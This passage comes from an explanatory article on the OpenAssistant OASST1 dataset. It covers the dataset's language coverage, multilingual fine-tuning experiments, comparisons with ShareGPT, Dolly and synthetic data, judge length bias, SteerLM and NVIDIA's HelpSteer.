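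The model also had outside help. In the main experiments, the new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations, though the team reported that its own model could write prompts too. Both Meta projects show how much a few thousand good replies can improve a model, but their main experiments used seeds only from OASST1, so they don't show that another good dataset would have done worse.

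### English, Spanish and 33 others

Meta's researchers used only the English part of OASST1. According to OpenAssistant, the full release has 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, together 71% of the total. Russian comes next with 9,089, then German with 5,279 and Chinese with 4,962. Köpf and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity by well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community.

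Further down the list, the amount of data has little to do with how many people speak a language. Catalan has 2,260 messages and Basque has 947, while Arabic has 666 and Hindi has none. Twenty-two languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each and together make up about 5% of the dataset.

Even these figures overstate the amount of conversation, because they include opening prompts that nobody answered. Finnish has 386 messages. Finished trees average between eight and nine messages, so Finnish would have only about 45 trees even if every message belonged to a finished one.

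Developers used OASST1 even for models in languages that make up little of the dataset. Librarian Bot lists AI Sweden's GPT-SW3 instruction models, which range from 126 million to 20 billion parameters, and the Japanese chat models Karasu and Qarasu. OASST1 contains 512 messages in Swedish and 1,018 in Japanese, which is very little to train an assistant on, so these teams probably relied on translations, other datasets or what the models could transfer from English.

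### How many languages does fine-tuning need?

Dettmers and colleagues trained Guanaco on conversations in many languages but left open how much this helped it outside English. Kew and colleagues tested this using Guanaco's training data.

The researchers started with 3,200 English conversations. They then made a series of versions, each time replacing another 200 English conversations with ones in a new language, first Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. Every version contained 3,200 conversations, and the share in other languages rose from zero to 31%. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each version and gave the models 300 AlpacaEval prompts translated into other languages. GPT-3.5 scored the replies from 1 to 6 for helpfulness.

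Adding the 200 Spanish conversations produced the biggest improvement. Scores levelled off when Russian was added too, and further languages made no substantial difference. Scores in languages missing from the fine-tuning data improved about as much as scores in those included, provided that Llama 2's pretraining data contained enough text in the missing languages. English scores stayed the same. The team found a similar pattern with Falcon 7B (in the few languages it could handle), Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, though two languages were usually enough for the 70B model.

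Part of this jump comes from the scoring, which automatically gave a 1 to any reply in the wrong language. The model trained only on English often made this mistake. A few Spanish examples seem to have taught a model to reply in the user's language, which is different from learning to write better Bulgarian or Korean.

Results on the other tasks support this reading. Sentence simplification, which also requires the model to write in the user's language, improved much as chat did. Scores on multiple-choice questions and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another did not improve consistently.

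Fine-tuning also couldn't make up for missing pretraining. Llama 2 7B's replies in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic looked convincing at first but were mostly nonsense. Llama 3 8B, pretrained on far more text, did much better in Greek and Hindi but was still weak in Icelandic.

The number of languages mattered more than the amount of text in each. When the team divided 400 non-English examples among more languages, scores rose steadily. Adding Spanish examples without adding languages helped less.

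Kew and colleagues also compared OASST1's native conversations with machine translations of the English ones, and found no significant difference between the resulting models. This is encouraging for a team working in Finnish or Swedish, since translation can provide thousands of examples where OASST1 has a few dozen conversations. However, they translated with GPT-3.5 and note that OpenAI's usage policy applies to the translations, so a team that wants to keep OASST1's permissive terms would need a different translator. The comparison also relied on an AI judge, which may miss phrasing that a native speaker would find odd.

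These results suggest that the other languages in Guanaco's data did help, mainly by teaching it to reply in the user's language, but that most of the 30 or so languages added little. Kew and colleagues cite a parallel study by Shaham and colleagues, who found that a small amount of multilingual data was also enough for Google's PaLM 2, a model with much broader language coverage.

Later training can weaken a model's other languages. When Ivison and colleagues applied DPO to Tülu 2 70B, its score on TydiQA, a question-answering test in 11 languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, even though its AlpacaEval score rose. They attribute the drop to a lack of multilingual data in both the fine-tuning and preference sets. A few hundred Spanish conversations may be enough to get a chatbot to answer in other languages, but it could still lose some of its skill in them during preference training that is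 mostly in English.

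## How did OASST1 compare with ShareGPT, Dolly and synthetic data?

In 2023 tests, models fine-tuned on OASST1 gave much better chat replies than models fine-tuned on Dolly, another human-written dataset. They did somewhat worse than models fine-tuned on replies from ChatGPT or GPT-4. GPT-4 judged most of the chat tests, and its bias toward long replies probably explains part of these gaps. On exam-style tests, OASST1 made little difference. NVIDIA later showed that the volunteers' ratings, which Guanaco's developers had ignored, could improve a model considerably.

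### One model, twelve datasets

The most useful comparison comes from the Tülu 1 study, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve datasets. They updated all the weights, made two passes through each dataset and allowed up to 2,048 tokens per example. Using the same length limit throughout made this comparison fairer than QLoRA's, which varied the limit by dataset, although the datasets still differed in size.

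ShareGPT data consists of chatbot conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that users shared online. Vicuna's developers never released their exact copy, so the Tülu team used a reconstruction with about five times as many examples as its version of OASST1. Dolly contains about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. GPT4-Alpaca combines Alpaca's machine-written prompts with new replies from GPT-4.

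Each model was scored on six tests: AlpacaEval, MMLU, school mathematics, general reasoning, programming, and the multilingual test TydiQA. The last column below shows the average score on the five tests other than AlpacaEval.

| Training data | Average training reply (tokens) | AlpacaEval win rate | Six-test average | Without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 70.5% | 42.0 | 36.3 |
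| GPT4-Alpaca | 161.8 | 63.1% | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| OASST1 | 212.5 | 58.1% | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 21.9% | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| Dolly | 91.3 | 13.7% | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | – | 33.6 |

OASST1 came third of the twelve datasets on both AlpacaEval and the six-test average, but its high average depends on AlpacaEval. On the other five tests, the OASST1 model scored slightly below the LLaMA model it started from, and Dolly scored higher than OASST1. A dataset of step-by-step solutions had the highest average on those five tests, 39.5, but won only 6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

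People wrote both Dolly and OASST1, but fine-tuning on Dolly made LLaMA better at exams and much worse at conversation than fine-tuning on OASST1 did. Knowing that a dataset is human-written therefore doesn't help much in predicting its effect. Dolly includes many tasks, such as classifying text or extracting facts from a passage, that need only short answers. Its prompts are on average more than three times as long as OASST1's, and its replies are less than half as long.

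OASST1's low five-test average comes entirely from TydiQA, where LLaMA's score fell from 43.2 to 33.4. The other four scores rose slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that datasets with little multilingual text make a model forget other languages, but that is an odd explanation here, because OASST1 covers 35 languages.

The format of the answers may better explain the OASST1 model's result on TydiQA. The benchmark supplies a passage and measures how closely the reply's wording matches a short reference answer, so a model that replies in full, friendly sentences loses points. GPT4-Alpaca, with its long replies, reduced the score to 23.5, while Dolly and FLAN v2 raised it. When the OASST1 model had to answer without the passage, its score fell only from 11.5 to 10.3. The model may have lost less of its multilingual ability than the main result suggests.

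Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one dataset is better than another. The model card for the Allen Institute for AI's *Open-Instruct Open Assistant 13B*, the released OASST1 model, lists an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.5% and a TydiQA score of 38.3. Each differs from the paper's figure by about five points, as much as OASST1 and GPT4-Alpaca differ on AlpacaEval.

### Toxic replies

The Tülu team also gave the models prompts designed to provoke hateful text about 14 groups of people, and used a classifier to count the toxic replies. LLaMA 13B produced toxic text 82.6% of the time. Fine-tuning on OASST1 cut this to 5.2%, close to ShareGPT's 2.5%, while fine-tuning on Dolly only cut it to 78.9%. OpenAssistant had told volunteers in its guidelines to be polite and to turn down highly inappropriate requests, which may explain the difference from Dolly.

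The effect depended on model size and the rest of the training data, though. At 7B, the OASST1 model still produced toxic text 39.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for ShareGPT. At 13B, training on the team's mixture of human-written datasets, which included OASST1, brought the rate back up to 76.9%. A developer who added some OASST1 to a larger mixture could not count on getting its safer behaviour.

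### What the win rates measure

Across the 13B models, AlpacaEval win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's replies. Wang and colleagues built a dummy judge that always picked the reply with more unique tokens. The win rates from this judge accounted for about 91% of the variation in the win rates from GPT-4.

GPT-4's preference for longer answers may partly reflect quality, since a fuller answer is often a better one. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same prompts, but GPT-4's replies are two and a half times as long, and the win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%. GPT-4 also writes much better than the model that produced Alpaca's replies, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from length.

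Length explains much of OASST1's lead over Dolly and some of its deficit against ShareGPT. It can't explain why GPT4-Alpaca, whose training replies were shorter, beat OASST1, or why Alpaca beat Dolly. In both cases the model-written dataset won, so GPT-4 may have rated those replies higher because they were better or because their style was closer to its own.

The choice of questions also favored OASST1, because 188 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from OpenAssistant. The paper doesn't break down the win rate by source. If the OASST1 model had won 75% of those 188 comparisons, it would have won only 53% of the rest, and the OpenAssistant prompts would have raised its overall score by about five points.

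In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human writing could also win with GPT-4 as the judge. They fine-tuned the open MPT models on 1,000 examples from LIMA, a dataset of long answers taken mostly from forums and how-to sites, and compared them with models fine-tuned on much larger instruction sets. One of these sets had 59,300 examples, a quarter from Dolly and the rest from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's models.

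GPT-4 preferred the LIMA models, while models trained on the larger sets scored higher on standard benchmarks. Combining 1,000 examples of each kind gave good results on both. OASST1 and Dolly differed in much the same way, which suggests that the kind of answer matters at least as much as whether a person wrote it.

The Tülu team's human evaluation provides only limited evidence about OASST1. Eighteen researchers and students compared replies to 332 prompts from three pairs of models. In one pair, Tülu 65B was trained on human and GPT data, and the other 65B model was trained only on the human-written mixture. The raters preferred Tülu, and the team concluded that human-written datasets were "lacking in comparison".

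The human evaluation didn't include a model trained on OASST1 alone, so it shows that distilled data improved on the human-written mixture, but not that ShareGPT was better than OASST1. On AlpacaEval, the 13B model trained on that mixture won 35.0% of comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the one trained on OASST1, because the mixture also contained Dolly, FLAN v2 and other data with short replies.

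### Two versions of Falcon

OpenAssistant ran a comparison of its own with Falcon 40B. It fine-tuned one copy on only the top-ranked OpenAssistant threads. For the other, it used a mixture of about 88,000 examples, a third of them from OpenAssistant and the rest from Vicuna's data, Dolly, and sets for coding, mathematics and questions about Wikipedia. Köpf and colleagues reported these results:

| Model | Chat rating (Elo) | OpenAI Evals | Coding |
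|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked threads only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, mixture | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The chat rating comes from another AI-judged comparison. OpenAI Evals is a set of tests OpenAI published with GPT-4. A lead of 139 rating points implies that the model trained only on OpenAssistant threads would beat the other about 69% of the time. It would also beat ChatGPT about 62% of the time, even though it solved an eighth as many coding problems. A developer who looked only at the chat rating would have chosen the weaker model for most practical work.

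The mixture also included second-ranked replies, so the two models differed in more than the added datasets. Still, the pattern matches the Tülu results, where OpenAssistant's conversations improved a model's chat replies but its skills in other areas had to come from other data.

### Did the rankings make RLHF work?

The comparisons so far used OASST1's replies. OpenAssistant also used the rankings for RLHF, with uneven results. With LLaMA 30B, the RLHF model had a chat rating of 1068, compared with 979 for the supervised model. The two scored about the same on OpenAI Evals (0.51 and 0.52), but the RLHF model scored lower on coding (0.15 compared with 0.20).

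*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study from NVIDIA, retested OpenAssistant's RLHF and supervised LLaMA 30B models on the Vicuna benchmark and found almost no difference between them. The RLHF model reached 94.2% of ChatGPT's score and the supervised model 93.2%. In Elo ratings calculated from all the pairwise results, the supervised model was 10 points ahead.

Köpf and colleagues suspected that the cause was ranking volunteers' replies instead of the model's own. This is plausible, because a reward model trained on volunteers' replies might learn to penalise the curt or misspelt text that a careless volunteer may write, but fail to penalise the fluent, wrong answers that a fine-tuned model is more likely to give. The project planned to test this by collecting rankings of its own models' replies, but it shut down that autumn.

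In *HelpSteer*, a later NVIDIA paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on OASST1's replies and then trained it on preferences with DPO. Training on OASST1's rankings raised the MT-Bench score from 6.29 to 6.98. Training on HH-RLHF, in which people chose between replies written by AI models, raised it to 6.94. So rankings of human-written replies were at least as useful here as a much larger set of rankings of model-written ones.

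That result shows that the rankings contained useful information. OpenAssistant's trouble may have come partly from reinforcement learning itself, which is hard to get working. The result doesn't settle the question, though, because HH-RLHF's replies came from Anthropic's models rather than the Llama model being trained.

### SteerLM: training on the ratings

Volunteers also rated individual messages for quality, humour, creativity, toxicity and other traits. Dong and colleagues used these ratings in SteerLM, a method meant to give some of the benefits of RLHF through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

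They first trained a model to predict seven of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9, from a prompt and its reply, and used it to label all the training conversations. Then they trained a chatbot to produce each reply given the prompt and the labels. In the basil example, the advice to "Water it every day" might carry the label "quality:2", and the more careful reply "quality:8". When the chatbot is in use, the developer asks for "quality:9". The chatbot can therefore learn from the bad reply without copying it, while Guanaco's recipe discarded such replies.

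Dong and colleagues tested the idea on an NVIDIA base model with 43 billion parameters. Trained on all of OASST1 without ratings, the model reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark. Adding the volunteers' ratings raised this to 96.2%, and replacing those ratings with predicted ones raised it to 102.7%. They think the predictions helped because they smoothed out differences between strict and lenient volunteers.

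Extra data and a further round of training brought the final model to 104.2%. Its replies averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT, and the researchers acknowledged that this extra length may have raised its GPT-4 scores. Twelve volunteers also ranked it above ChatGPT and Guanaco 65B, but the margins of error overlapped.

Dong and colleagues argued that SteerLM used OASST1 more efficiently than Guanaco did. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the two had different base models and SteerLM's final version also used other data. Testing the claim would require ordinary fine-tuning of the same 43B model on only the best replies, which they didn't do. The increase from 79.7% to 96.2% shows how much the ratings helped a model trained on every reply.

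### Why NVIDIA collected HelpSteer

While working on SteerLM, NVIDIA's researchers found that some replies in OASST1 were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. Models trained on the dataset were also weak at summarising, rewriting, classifying, and answering questions about a given text. The HelpSteer team suspected that volunteers had avoided such tasks because they involve long passages.

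OASST1's ratings include scores for creativity and humour but no separate score for correctness. Creativity correlated only weakly with the quality rating (0.34), and humour hardly at all (−0.10).

For HelpSteer, the team collected 10,459 prompts, with extra weight on the neglected tasks, and had an NVIDIA model write four replies to each. About 200 paid and trained raters in the United States scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated replies remained. Helpfulness correlated much more strongly with correctness (0.85) than with verbosity (0.26).

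The team then trained Llama 2 70B with SteerLM on OASST1 conversations, changing only the source of the ratings between runs.

| Ratings used | MT-Bench | Average reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 604 |
| OASST1 | 6.90 | 825 |
| HelpSteer | 7.36 | 1,022 |
| Both | 7.54 | 1,193 |

Better information about the quality of the same human-written replies raised the score by more than a point. OASST1's ratings alone produced about half of that gain, but they added only 0.18 points once HelpSteer's were available. Replies also grew longer as the scores rose, so GPT-4's bias toward long replies may have contributed. That bias can't explain all of the gain, because Llama 2 Chat wrote even longer replies and scored only 6.86. Human raters preferred the best SteerLM model to Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons.

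HelpSteer's raters judged a model's replies, as Köpf and colleagues had wanted to do. But the raters also had training, clearer instructions and a separate scale for correctness, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most. Correctness was certainly important, because leaving out that rating cut the score from 7.54 to 6.92.

NVIDIA followed HelpSteer with *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, but researchers still use the original HelpSteer. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of adjusting a model's behaviour without retraining it, used the original to test control over helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, partly because people had labelled it.

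### Human and synthetic data since 2023

Developers have largely moved to synthetic data for replies. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes model-generated examples as a common choice, especially because writing them by hand is so expensive. The distinction between human and synthetic data has also become less clear. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) notes that people can correct synthetic examples and models can improve human-written ones.

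*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people should still write the prompts. It paired about 454,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations with new replies written by open models, and compared this data with Magpie, a family of datasets in which models write both the prompts and the replies.

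On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.82 with the human prompts and 6.40 with the best version of Magpie. Two of the three other base models also scored higher with the human prompts. OLMo 2 13B scored higher with Magpie overall but lower on first-turn questions, possibly because that version of Magpie included follow-up questions and the new data did not.

The advantage remained when Ma and colleagues compared equal numbers of examples (49,052) and used the same model to write the replies. Human prompts scored 6.20 and Magpie 5.61. They attribute this gap entirely to the prompts, but their 49,052 examples were the highest-scoring ninth of a much larger set, so some of the gap may come from selection.

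Which model wrote the replies mattered even more. When the team kept the chatbots' original replies from 2023 and chose the best one for each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4.15. Replacing those replies with ones from Llama 3.1 405B added 2.67 points, several times the gain from using human prompts.

The study lists OASST2 and Dolly as human-written datasets but didn't train on either, so it doesn't directly test volunteers' replies. Together with the earlier results, it suggests that people now contribute most by supplying real questions and judging answers, while strong models write better training replies than most volunteers can. That would make OASST1's prompts and rankings more useful than its replies, although the replies were its main attraction in 2023.

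The legal argument for human-written replies has also weakened. Ma and colleagues chose open models partly so they could release the data under permissive terms, which developers who relied on ChatGPT in 2023 couldn't do.

Synthetic replies still have limits outside English. The team translated its prompts into Japanese and had the same open models answer them. Models trained on this data followed Japanese instructions well but did poorly when a task required knowledge of Japanese culture. Native speakers might supply some of the missing knowledge, though the study didn't test this.
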